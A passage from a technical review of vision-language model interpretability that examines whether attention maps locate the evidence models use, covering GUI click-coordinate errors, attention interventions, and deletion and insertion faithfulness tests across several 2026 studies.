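In contrast to the studies above, Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do MLLMs Really See It* that misplaced attention is a main cause of errors in complex scenes. Unlike Mann and colleagues, they measure attention to the annotated target, using the last layer and the model's generated tokens.

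Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is a function of the concentration score $s$:

$$R_a = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(\log s)\right)$$

Since $\tanh(\log s) = (s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$, the formula simplifies to

$$R_a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+1}$$

It converts the concentration score to a scale from 0 to 1. A target that gets no more than its share of attention has a value of 0.5, and the street sign, with a concentration score of 2.4, has a value of about 0.85.

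On part of GQA, models with higher average scores were also more accurate, and this held within model series too. But this doesn't establish that attention causes the difference in accuracy, because a better-trained model may be better at both locating objects and answering questions. The comparison between models also doesn't show whether a single model is right more often when it puts more attention on the target.

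Ou and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they multiplied the weights on the region relevant to the answer by a fixed factor, using 100 random GQA questions:

| Factor applied to attention on the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 14% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.0 | 3% |

With the attention halved, the model got only three fewer of the 100 questions right, which could easily be chance. The fall from 14 to 3 is much harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that the model needed some access to the target for most of the questions it got right.

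Cutting the attention weights by 90% led to four more wrong answers, and removing the last tenth led to another seven. These results don't suggest that accuracy rises steadily with attention. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, access to the target matters more than the exact amount of attention on it. That would help explain why the target's brightness on a heatmap is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right.

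The experiment has two serious limitations. Ou and colleagues don't report a control that reduced attention to another region of the same size, so part of the loss may come from disturbing the model in general. The starting accuracy is also strangely low. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 62% on GQA in the experiments on sinks, so the sample, the prompt or the scoring in this experiment must have been unusual.

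Fan, Luo and colleagues got small gains by increasing attention inside the annotated box. This gives some support from the opposite direction, although the box also served as a hint. Together, the two experiments make it likely that attention to the target sometimes affects the answer.

Even so, misplaced attention doesn't explain all the errors in Ou and colleagues' own examples. They asked Qwen3-VL for the text on a pool beside a blue chair. Its written reasoning mentioned the small sign next to the chair, but the model read the sign as "4FT11" instead of "4FT12". In another example, the model read an angle on a protractor as 50° instead of 42°. In both cases it named the right object but misread it, much as BLIP-2 misread "moma".

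### Failing to attend and failing afterwards

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in which the model neglects the relevant region from errors that arise after it has attended there. The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of photographs, each consisting of a photograph and a copy in which one to five objects have been recoloured, removed or moved. The model has to find the differences, which is hard to do by guessing from the wording of the question.

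Researchers describe two kinds of failure. In *perceptual blindness*, the model barely attends to the changed region and guesses. In *perception-reasoning dissociation*, the model attends to the right region but describes the change incorrectly. For example, it might attend to a chair that has changed colour but describe it as having moved.

The attention maps that illustrate these failures are individual examples, so they don't show how common each failure is. The answers of the twelve models that Lv and colleagues tested give some indirect evidence. Every pair differed, but as the scenes became more crowded and the changes smaller, the share of pairs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled "the same" rose from 76.0% to 90.1%. One would expect this rise if the model missed more of the changes, whether because it attended elsewhere or because it couldn't resolve the detail.

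GPT-4o, by contrast, contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones when Lv and colleagues asked whether the photographs were the same and, separately, whether they were different. The researchers suggest that large models tend to agree with whatever the question assumes when they are unsure of what they see. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation against the model's attention.

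Another result from Lv and colleagues is harder to interpret as evidence of dissociation. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on estimating the number of differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it then described were real. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", although a model can get the number right without finding the right differences. They also told the model its own estimate and asked it to find that many differences, which may have encouraged it to invent some.

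To explain blindness, they measured how Qwen2.5-VL distributes its attention while it reasons. In the early layers, the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the user's question) received a large share of the attention. Attention to the image declined as the reasoning went on. This decline leaves less visual information for the later words, but it doesn't show that the remaining attention went to the wrong place.

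A model can attend to the right region and still fail in a part that the heatmap doesn't cover. After the attention step in each layer, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In the answers that Lv and colleagues classified as unfaithful, the feed-forward step changed the vectors more than it did in faithful ones, while the attention step looked similar in both. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model collecting the right evidence and then processing it badly.

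Mann and colleagues found related evidence by tracking how far the correct answer led its strongest competitor in each layer. In the layers where they saw visual information being integrated most strongly, feed-forward networks accounted for 47.6% to 82.1% of the increase in this lead. In LLaVA-1.5, right and wrong answers began to separate around layer 21, after layers 14 to 19, which Liu and colleagues had selected for locating evidence.

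The division of labour isn't that clear, though. Mann and colleagues could already predict with 82.3% accuracy whether LLaVA-1.5 would answer correctly from its hidden states at layer 17. They also attribute to attention 72% of the changes in layers 21 to 28, where support for the correct answer often weakens. A model can attend to the right patches in one layer and take misleading information from other tokens, including text, in a later one.

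To sort errors by cause, a researcher could combine the interventions from these studies. Starting with a wrong answer, they could darken everything outside the target without enlarging it, and then enlarge it:

| What happens | Likely cause of the original error |
|---|---|
| Darkening the surroundings corrects the answer | The model attended elsewhere, or distractors outweighed the evidence |
| Only enlarging the target corrects it | The model couldn't see the detail |
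| Neither corrects it, although attention was on the target | The model misused the evidence or lacked the necessary knowledge |

The original attention map helps separate the cases in the first row. If the target was dark in that map, the model probably hadn't found it. If the target was already bright, the model had more likely found the evidence but given too much weight to something else.

### Why attention can matter without predicting success

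The results are compatible because attention to the target can be necessary for many correct answers and still be a poor predictor of correctness, especially when the model nearly always attends to the target.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when it attends to the target and 20% when it doesn't. Attention then makes a large difference, 40 percentage points. But its correlation with correctness depends on how often the model finds the target:

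| How often the model attends to the target | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers with attention on the target | Correlation between attention and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 59.2% | 96% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 56.0% | 82% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 33% | 0.41 |

In the first row, almost every failure is a case of "seeing but not believing", so an attention map is nearly useless for detecting errors. In the last row, most failures come with misplaced attention, so the map is a moderately good warning, even though attention has the same effect on the answer in both rows.

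This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Text in a TextVQA photograph is often easy to locate even when it is hard to read, so a model may attend to it on most of the questions it gets wrong. GQA scenes can contain many similar objects, which gives a model more chances to choose the wrong one. The studies also read attention from different layers and tokens, and Ou and colleagues compare different models, which is a different kind of evidence from comparing one model's answers.

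To tell which row a real model resembles, we need to know how often attention was on the target when the model answered wrongly, with each example judged against a threshold set in advance. The average attention ratio doesn't show this. Mann and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They manually checked 100 of LLaVA-1.5's failures on POPE and found attention compactly focused on the relevant object in about 15. They didn't count diffuse maps, so the share of failures with any attention on the object could be considerably higher.

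## Why can a model attend to the right region and give the wrong coordinates?

In some tasks, a VLM has to give a position instead of a word. An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "Save the file", and has to give the coordinates of the point to click. Researchers call this graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. Similarly, a model that can zoom into a photograph has to give the coordinates of a box around the part to enlarge. In both cases, the model can attend to the right region and still give the wrong coordinates. Researchers can compare the attention map with the answer directly because both indicate positions in the image.

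### Writing a position in digits

Most of these models write positions as ordinary text, often on a scale from 0 to 999 or 1000 along each side of the image. Qwen models also split each number into digits, so 789 becomes the three tokens 7, 8 and 9 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *BAMI*, 2026). The model picks the digits one at a time, and each choice depends on the digits before it.

Suppose the street sign lies between 712 and 792 horizontally and between 304 and 344 vertically. The model should write the left, top, right and bottom edges as 712, 304, 792, 344. If it gets only the last digit of the first number wrong and writes 717, the box loses 5 of its 80 units of width and still fits well. If it gets only the first digit wrong and writes 212, the box becomes 580 units wide and its centre moves from 752 to 502, well to the left of the sign. After writing 212, the model may also write 292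 for the right edge, because that gives a box of a sensible width, but this box misses the sign completely.

The training loss doesn't measure distance. For a sequence of digits $d_1, d_2, \dots$ it is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}, \text{image}, \text{text})$$

so it depends only on the probability the model gave to each correct digit. *BAMI* illustrates the problem with a true value of 789. The number 189 has one wrong digit and is 600 units away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is only 12 units away. The paper concludes that training optimises the number of wrong digits instead of the distance.

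That claim is slightly overstated. Under this loss, a model that is unsure whether a button is at 789 or 801 does best by dividing its probability between those two numbers, and gains nothing by giving any to 189. Writing coordinates as digits makes a large error possible but not likely. Digits cause the most trouble around round numbers. For example, 799 and 800 are adjacent but share no digits, and a model that starts with 7 and continues as if it had started with 8 could write 700.

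### The true box and the predicted box

Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in two systems that write boxes, Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool and Pixel Reasoner, a model trained to zoom into images while it reasons. Both answered questions from V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs. The researchers kept the cases in which the final answer was wrong and the predicted box's intersection over union with the true box was below 0.1. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The sign's box that starts at 212 and ends at 792 has a value of 0.14, just too high to be included, while the one that ends at 292 has a value of 0.

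Wu and colleagues computed the concentration scores of the predicted box and the true box at each layer. If the written coordinates reflected where the model attended, the predicted box should score higher. But in the middle layers of both systems, the true box scored higher on average. In late layers, the predicted box could score higher. They conclude that the model finds the evidence in the middle layers, then its attention drifts to the wrong region in the layers that produce the coordinates.

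With its tool, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 86.4% of the few hundred V\* questions correctly, and only the other 13.6% could have met the criteria, so the averages probably rest on a few dozen cases at most. Because all of these cases are failures, they don't show how often a model that attends to the right place writes the wrong box. They also don't show whether late layers attend just as weakly to the true box when the model writes it correctly, in which case the drift couldn't explain the errors.

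The two boxes may also differ in size, and the concentration score favours small regions. If both boxes receive the same total attention, a true box of 2 tokens scores ten times as high as a predicted box of 20. Targets in V\* are small, so this could explain part of the true box's lead in the middle layers. It could not explain the reversal, because the boxes stay the same size across layers.

A more likely explanation for the reversal is that the model attends to a region because it has already written that region's coordinates. Wu and colleagues average attention over text tokens that can include the model's generated reasoning as well as the question. Once a model has written 212 as the left edge, attending near 212 would help it choose the right edge, whatever led it to write 212. If the average also includes words written after the model zoomed into the wrong region, those words will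 refer to that region too.

Attention maps from the question's tokens could show whether the shift toward the wrong box precedes the wrong coordinates or results from them. In a causal model, these tokens can't attend to later ones, so the coordinates don't affect their maps. If late layers attend more to the wrong box than the right one even in these maps, the shift came before the model wrote the coordinates. If the shift appears only in maps from generated tokens, it may be a consequence of the error. A map averaged over both kinds of token can't distinguish these cases.

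### From a region to a click

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Forward Beats Two*, report a much larger gap between attention and coordinates on screenshots. (They are a different team from the one behind *Seeing but Not Believing*.) They used Qwen3-VL-4B and turned the map of each layer into a few candidate regions:

1. Keep the brightest tenth of the map.
2. Join neighbouring bright patches, including diagonal neighbours, into connected regions.
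3. Rank the regions by total brightness multiplied by $|c|^{0.7}$, where $|c|$ is the number of patches in region $c$.
4. Draw a rectangle around each of the top regions and extend it on every side by 30% of its longer side.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the top-ranked region covered the target in 69.0% of cases at the best layers, which were between 19 and 23, but in only 14.0% at the last layer. At the best layer, the top five regions covered the target far more often than the model clicked correctly. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a second attempt, using an enlarged crop around its first prediction.

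| Benchmark | Target in the top five regions | Correct clicks | Correct clicks with a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 93.5% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| UI-Vision | 85.1% | 24.9% | 26.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the difference the "Region-to-Point Gap" and take it to mean that the model finds the right region but can't convert it into a point. But the region test is easier to pass, because the target can be in any of five large regions, while the model gets only one click. If the brightest tenth of the map formed five equal squares, each would cover 2% of the screen. The added margin would make each square 1.6 times as wide and as high, so together they would cover about 26% of the screen. A small target placed at random would then fall inside one of them about a quarter of the time.

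A fairer comparison uses one region. The model's clicks averaged 50.3% correct across the four benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. If the 69.0% refers to the same four, the gap is about 19 points instead of 40 or 60. Even that may overstate the map's advantage, because a region can cover a button while the region's centre, the natural place to click, lies outside the button.

The second attempts also suggest that the model fails differently on the two benchmarks. Zooming in helps when the first click lands close enough to the target for the crop to contain it. It added 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 2 on UI-Vision, where the gap between regions and clicks was largest, so most of the wrong clicks on UI-Vision were probably not near misses. The model may have had the target among its five candidates and chosen another.

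The fall from 69.0% to 14.0% is hard to interpret because the map isn't the attention the model used. Liu and colleagues recompute it by averaging the vectors of all the instruction's tokens into one query and then applying the softmax over the image tokens alone. Suppose the target patch has a score of 10 before the softmax for one of ten instruction words, and every other score is 0. In an image of 1,000 patches, that word's attention weight on the target is 0.96, and the average weight across the ten words is about 0.10. If the queries are averaged first, the target's score becomes 1 and its weight is less than 0.003. The ranking of the patches is unchanged in this example, but it can change when several patches compete.

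At the last layer, an instruction token's attention changes only that token's own final vector, and no later layer can pass the change to other positions. The model generates coordinates from the vectors at later positions, so the instruction's attention could fall to 14.0% at the last layer without affecting the click. Falls in earlier layers could matter, but they may also mean that the text tokens already contain the image information required. Song and colleagues' masking experiments suggest that this is the case in Qwen2.5-VL after about layer 18.

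### Amplifying the target

Liu and colleagues tested whether the bright regions affect the click by adding 5.5 to the attention scores of the image tokens in the selected region and subtracting 5.5 from the scores of all other image tokens. After the softmax, this multiplies the weight of a patch inside the region, relative to one outside it, by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by at most 2.2 points. When they instead raised the scores of the same number of random image tokens and lowered the rest, accuracy changed little or fell, by at most 1.1 points.

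The control is good and makes it likely that these regions have some causal effect on the coordinates, but the effect is small for such a strong intervention. If the main problem were that evidence about the target fades, a 60,000-fold boost should recover more than 2.2 points of the roughly 19-point gap. The selected region comes from the model's own map and is sometimes wrong, which limits the possible gain, but by the paper's count it covers the target in about two thirds of cases.

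The random intervention also lowered accuracy surprisingly little, by 1.1 points, even though it suppressed most of the target's tokens. If the click depended on attending to those tokens at that stage, accuracy should have fallen much more. Either the model could get the information elsewhere, such as from text tokens that had already collected it, or the intervention came too late to matter much.

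Liu and colleagues' trained system, InnerZoom, gains more. It fetches the vision encoder's features for the regions found at layer 19 and feeds them into four later layers. On four benchmarks it scored 3.6 to 6.4 points higher than a model trained on the same data without this mechanism. However, the fetched features come from before the step that merges neighbouring patches, so they contain finer detail than the language model normally receives. The gain may come from that detail as much as from preserving evidence the model already had.

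### Which mistakes models make

*BAMI* sorts errors without using attention. It examines 50 errors that TianXi-Action-7B, a model trained for GUI grounding, made on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each error, the researchers hid random parts of the screenshot 300 times, recorded where the model clicked each time, and plotted the clicks as a heatmap.

| Type of error | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 54% | A similar element or misleading wording distracts the model |
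| Precision | 20% | The model identifies the target but clicks beside it |
| Knowledge | 14% | The model doesn't recognise the target |
| Other | 12% | No clear pattern |

Only the precision errors clearly fit the description "right region, wrong coordinates". With 50 cases, their true share could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. Ambiguity errors fit the five-region result better, because when several buttons look similar, the model can have the right one among its candidates and still select another.

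The paper attributes both ambiguity errors and precision errors to number tokens, which is doubtful. A wrong digit would send the click to an arbitrary place, often an empty one, but in an ambiguity error the coordinates correctly locate the wrong button. Rounding can't explain the precision errors either, because on a screen 3,840 pixels wide, rounding to a scale of 1,000 moves a click by about 2 pixels at most, and the paper describes misses of tens or even hundreds of pixels.

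A consistent offset can also come from the training data. In Chauhan and Ilyasov's phone data, typing actions had no screen position, and their software recorded them all at (0, 0). A model that wasn't told the action type learned to click too far towards that corner. In the one run they examined, its clicks were on average a tenth of the screen's width left of their targets. When they removed the typing actions and retrained the model, the share of clicks within 0.10 of the target rose from 25.6% to 35.5%. In another version, a software fault apparently removed the image tokens' two-dimensional positions, and accuracy fell by nine points.

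### Is the target chosen before the first digit?

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, place the error earlier than Wu and colleagues do. They argue that a model largely settles on a target during prefill, the pass in which it processes the image and the instruction before writing anything. At each step $t$ they took the attention from the last token to the image, averaged over all layers, and computed its centre and spread:

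$$\mu_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\,p_i, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_i a_t(i)\,\lVert p_i - \mu_t \rVert^2$$

Here $a_t(i)$ is the share of attention on image token $i$, and $p_i$ is the token's position. In Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the spread of attention was large at the end of prefill, dropped sharply after the first generated token and then stayed low. When the final click was wrong, the centre of attention stayed far from the target throughout the answer.

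The drop shows that attention narrows early, but it comes after prefill, so the model might equally be making its choice at that moment. The comparison of right and wrong clicks has a similar weakness, because Lin and colleagues grouped the cases by outcome. If the model started in the wrong place and recovered, the case would count as a right click, so the wrong clicks can't show how often the model recovers. To measure that, they would need to group cases by where attention was at the end of prefill.

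The centre of the attention can also be far from the target. If half the attention is on the correct button at the left edge of the screen and half is on a similar button at the right edge, the centre is in the middle, where there may be nothing.

The Re-Prefill method gives the model a second pass over the screenshot and instruction, along with the image tokens that received high attention in the first pass. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

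| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second pass | 65.8% |
| First-pass image vectors repeated, no second pass | 66.0% |
| Second pass with random image tokens | 69.1% |
| Second pass with all image tokens | 69.4% |
| Second pass with highly attended image tokens | 70.1% |

The second pass helps, which supports the view that something goes wrong before the model writes the coordinate digits. But randomly chosen tokens account for 3.3 of the 4.3 points gained, so choosing tokens by attention adds only 1.0. Much of the benefit may come from token order. In the first pass, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, while in the second they come after a processed copy of it and can.

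### Reading the click from attention

If the error comes from writing the coordinates as digits, a system could skip that step and click where attention is highest. TAG, an early method, did this using a model's existing attention, without further training. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) notes that TAG depends on the underlying model and on rules of thumb for choosing text tokens and attention heads.

*GUI-Actor* (2025) trains the attention instead. The model outputs a special token in place of coordinates, and a new attention component compares that token's final vector with the features of every patch. During training, every patch that touches the target's box counts as correct, so the model isn't penalized for choosing another part of the same button, as it would be if trained on a single point. The table compares systems built on Qwen2-VL-7B with the same training data. The verifier is a second model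 that checks up to 20 candidate positions in order of attention and accepts the first one that looks right.

| System | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a box | 84.4% | 13.8% |
| Writes a point | 87.0% | 15.6% |
| GUI-Actor | 89.5% | 40.7% |
| GUI-Actor with verifier | 90.9% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Actor, original model frozen | 74.9% | 22.9% |
| Frozen version with verifier | 83.8% | 35.8% |

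The frozen version is some of the best evidence that a model can represent a location without being able to write its coordinates. The unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it had to write coordinates. Training only the new parts, with the model's own parameters unchanged, raised the score to 22.9%. Some of the ability to locate targets may lie in the new parts, which have about 100 million parameters and were trained on about a million screenshots.

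Trained attention can also pick the wrong place. The verifier raised the frozen version's score by 13 points, which means that a correct position was often among the candidates but not ranked first. Some of these cases may be harmless. For the instruction "check shopping cart", both a text link and an icon would have worked, but the annotators had marked only the icon.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *V2P*, found two common faults in heatmaps from this kind of system. Some attention went to the background, and attention on the target was spread evenly instead of peaking at the centre, so clicks on small elements could land just outside them. They added a penalty for attention outside the target and replaced the equal labels inside it with a bell-shaped curve peaking at the centre. Their model scored 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor, with both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.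 Removing the curve lowered the score by 5.0 points, and removing the penalty as well lowered it by another 3.2.

Nearly half of its clicks on that benchmark were still wrong. Newer models that write digits have since caught up with it or passed it. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 53.1% in Liu and colleagues' tests, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which its developers trained for GUI tasks, scored 78.0% in Lin and colleagues' tests. These models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of the two output formats, but their scores show that a model can write positions in digits and still click accurately.

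## Does the answer depend on the region the map marks?

Researchers can compare a click directly with an attention map, but most answers are words. For these, they have to change the image and see what happens to the answer. They either hide the region that the map marks (a deletion test) or show only that region on a blank image (an insertion test). Raw attention does poorly on these tests compared with the best alternatives, although the size of the gap depends on how researchers extract the attention from the model and how they score the map.

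### How the tests work

For the street photograph, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full image and record its answer and the answer's probability.
2. Rank the patches from the brightest on the map to the darkest.
3. Hide the top patches, for example by painting them grey or blurring them, and ask the same question again.
4. Hide the same number of random patches in a fresh copy of the image, as a control.

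If the answer depends on the marked region, hiding that region should change the answer more often than hiding random patches. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the patches with the most attention first, which should quickly bring the original answer back.

Some papers report how many answers change after a single deletion. Others hide more and more patches and track $\ell$, the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, rescaled so that the full image gives 1 and the blank image gives 0:

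$$c(k) = \frac{\ell(k) - \ell_{\text{blank}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad S_m = \frac{1}{m}\int_0^m c(k)\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of the image that is hidden, and $S_m$ is the average height of the curve up to a share $m$. Low scores are better for deletion and high scores for insertion. Suppose that, for each of two maps, $c$ has fallen to 0.4 once 30% of the photograph is hidden. If the first map's curve falls steadily, its score is 0.70. If the second map's curve falls to 0.4 within the first 5% and stays there, its score is 0.45, because that map ranked the important patches first.

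### Necessary and sufficient regions

A deletion test measures whether a region is necessary, given everything else in the picture. Showing the model only that region measures whether the region is sufficient. Suppose the question is the name of a street, and the name appears on both a street sign and a shop front. Either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. With the sign hidden, the model can still read the name on the shop front, so a deletion test would suggest that the sign didn't matter even if the model had read it. If the question is instead which of two signs hangs higher, the model needs to see both, so each sign is necessary but not sufficient.

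Hiding both copies of the name would reveal the redundancy, but a researcher has to know which regions to hide together. Neighbouring patches cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model can often recognise a bus from the patches still visible between scattered grey squares.

Masked images are also unlike the photographs a model saw in training, so an answer may change because the image is strange. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran insertion tests with seven kinds of map on pictures from the OpenPSG dataset. With all seven, the original response was less likely when the top 5% of pixels were restored to a blank canvas than when the canvas was left blank. A few fragments of a picture can evidently mislead a model more than no picture. The random control corrects for some of this, but a grey block over a whole object looks strange in a different way from grey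 squares scattered over the image.

Hiding equal areas doesn't remove equal amounts of information, since a patch of small print contains more than a patch of sky. A map that favours busy texture could therefore look faithful just because hiding the patches it marks removes more information. To address this, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, also measure the hidden patches' share of the image's compressed file size. As a further control, they hide patches in order of texture, without using any map.

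### Mapping an image by asking about strips

*AnswerMap* (2026) builds a map from a model's answers instead of its attention. The researchers cut the image into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical strips and show each one to the model alone. They ask whether the thing in the query is present, and record the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The value of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is

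$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the row containing the street sign gets a probability of 0.9 and the column containing it gets 0.8, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.09. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions, one for each row and column, instead of 64, one for each cell.

If the query matches two objects, such as one sign at the top left and another at the bottom right, this shortcut makes the map also highlight the top right and bottom left, where there may be nothing. On a sample of 296 examples, the map agreed best with the model's own pointing with six strips per side and was almost uninformative with 40, when the strips were too thin to recognise anything in. The researchers also multiply a map from three strips per side by one from five, which again takes 16 questions.

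They argue that the method guarantees reliance on the image, because the strips carry no labels and the question never changes. The map was flat when the image was blank. But the guarantee covers only the map, which comes from 16 new questions, not the model's original answer. A model could guess a street's name from the question and still recognise the sign when shown a strip containing it. The map would then mark the sign even though the answer hadn't depended on it.

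### AnswerMap's two tests

The researchers first asked the model to point at the object in the query, then measured the probability that the map was brighter in the cell containing that point than in a random cell. This score, which the paper calls AUC, is 0.5 for a map with no information. For the deletion test, they took questions the model had answered correctly, painted the image grey in the 8 of 64 cells where the map was brightest, and counted how many answers changed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, using 800 phrases from RefCOCOg for pointing, and TextVQA and GQA for deletion.

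| Map | Score at the model's point | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
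| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Occlusion hides one cell at a time and records how much the output changes. Token activation measures how strongly the vector at each image position points towards a generated word. Combining three and five strips raised the pointing score from 0.824 to 0.853.

The pointing test favours the strip method, because pointing and judging strips both require the model to find the same phrase. It is also close to an ordinary localisation test on this dataset, since the model's point fell inside the annotated box for 94.5% of the phrases. Deletion is better evidence of what the answers depended on. In the deletion test, the strips' advantage over attention is large, but their advantage over occlusion nearly disappears in the three other models tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the TextVQA figures are 51.1% for strips and 50.3% for occlusion.

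On TextVQA, hiding the region that attention marked changed more than twice as many answers as hiding a random one, so attention carried some information about what mattered. On GQA, attention did no better than chance. The researchers, who were comparing their own method with baselines they had set up themselves, conclude that attention fails both tests, but that is too strong for TextVQA.

Blurring the regions instead of greying them changed the TextVQA figures by at most 1.3 points, so the results don't depend on the colour grey. But blurred and grey regions are both unnatural, and they might disrupt a model's answers equally.

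Nearly half of the correct TextVQA answers stayed the same when the researchers deleted the region that the strips had marked. Some of those questions didn't require the image, and the researchers identified them by hiding the whole image. Deleting the marked region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that didn't. The second figure is strange because those answers had stayed the same without any image. Random deletion changed only 2.4% of them, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the model guesses well when it has no image but reads some other word when only the right word is covered.

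The low figure for attention on GQA is also ambiguous. The marked regions may have been irrelevant, or the rest of the picture may have supplied the same evidence. *AnswerMap* cites a study of this question by Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, and summarises it as finding that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input and that often no attended region is individually necessary. That pattern alone doesn't make attention unfaithful. If hiding all the attended regions together changes the answer, they were redundant with one another. If the answer stays the same, it came from elsewhere in the image or from the question.

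The strip maps also help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On POPE's questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, 223 of them wrongly. The map's highest value was higher for a correct "yes" than for a wrong one 83.3% of the time, whereas the sharpness of attention was useless for this in the three older models that Mann and colleagues tested.

Two other results are weaker than they first appear. The strips located RefCOCOg objects more often than the medical model Lingshu-7B did by pointing (57.7% against 46.7%), but about 30% of Lingshu-7B's replies contained no readable position and were counted as misses. About two thirds of its readable replies were right. The paper also reports that a crop of the marked region corrects half of Qwen3-VL-4B's wrong answers on TextVQA, but there were only 42 wrong answers, and a random crop corrected 38%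 of them. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%.

### Why did attention score below chance?

A score of 0.380 is lower than an uninformative map would get, and it means the map was systematically dark where the model pointed. Yet Liu and colleagues' profiled layers scored above 88% on a similar measure in both Qwen2.5-VL models. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

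The pointing score depends on the layer chosen. *AnswerMap* used 200 examples to select a single "best" layer for each model, which was layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B. This layer had a lower pointing score than the last layer, so its 0.380 isn't the best that a single layer of this model can achieve. *AnswerMap* probably chose it because the map's centre correlated better with the model's point (0.224, against −0.036 for the last layer). In Qwen3-VL-8B, the layer selected in the same way scored 0.634.

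A few visual attention sinks, the paper's own explanation, can't push a ranking score that low. If ten patches out of 256 always outrank the target and the others do so half the time, the score is still 0.48. A broader pattern could lower the score that far. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined four recent VLMs on 1,800 questions and found attention disproportionately concentrated along the image border. In a 16 by 16 grid, 60 of the 256 patches lie on the border. If all 60 outrank an interior target and the interior patches are in random order, the score is 0.38.

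That match with the observed figure may be a coincidence, but the objects in RefCOCOg tend to be central. The centre of the image falls inside the target box 40.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a random point. A map that is bright around the edges will therefore tend to be dark where the objects are.

Removing the part of the map that doesn't depend on the question makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention averaged over layers and heads was highest at the top-left image token for 89% of COCO questions. Its brightest point hit the object in the question only 9.7% of the time, about half as often as a random token. They then compared several maps over six models, including Zhang and colleagues' relative attention:

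| Map | Brightest point on the object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 22.1% | 0.670 |
| Relative attention, all layers | 66.4% | 0.788 |
| Relative attention, layer chosen with annotated boxes | 73.1% | 0.815 |

In this comparison, the relative attention correction tripled the hit rate, while choosing a layer afterwards added less than seven points. *AnswerMap* didn't test relative attention. It tested a version of Kang and colleagues' localisation heads, but selected the heads separately for each image, which Kang and colleagues had already found to work much worse than using a fixed set.

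Masking the brightest patches is a riskier correction. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested this on 100 images from V\*, removing every image token that received more than a set multiple of its equal share of attention. In the Qwen3 models, between 25% and 86% of the removed tokens lay inside the target box, so the mask removed the target as well.

The query text may also contribute. Fu and colleagues read attention from the last token of the prompt. *AnswerMap* doesn't state which text tokens it used, and if it averaged over the whole prompt, that could have diluted its map.

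Finally, different scores can give opposite impressions of the same map. On V\*, the gradient-weighted attention that Fu and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.732, meaning the target was generally brighter than most of the image. Yet the map's brightest point fell on the target in only 2.7% of cases.

Some studies do find unprocessed attention on the target. In the RefCOCO examples that *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows, attention averaged over all heads falls on the right object. These are selected examples, though, so they don't show how often this happens. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with maps of where people look when searching a scene. Attention from the decoder layers of a Qwen and a Gemma model matched these maps less well than the models' own answers did, which is closer to the result in *AnswerMap*.

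The below-chance result is therefore good evidence against reading location from one raw attention layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, but weak evidence that the model's attention contains no location information. Whether a corrected map is also faithful is a separate question. Fu and colleagues report that their corrected map ranked first in deletion and insertion tests on COCO, which is encouraging, although they too were testing their own method.

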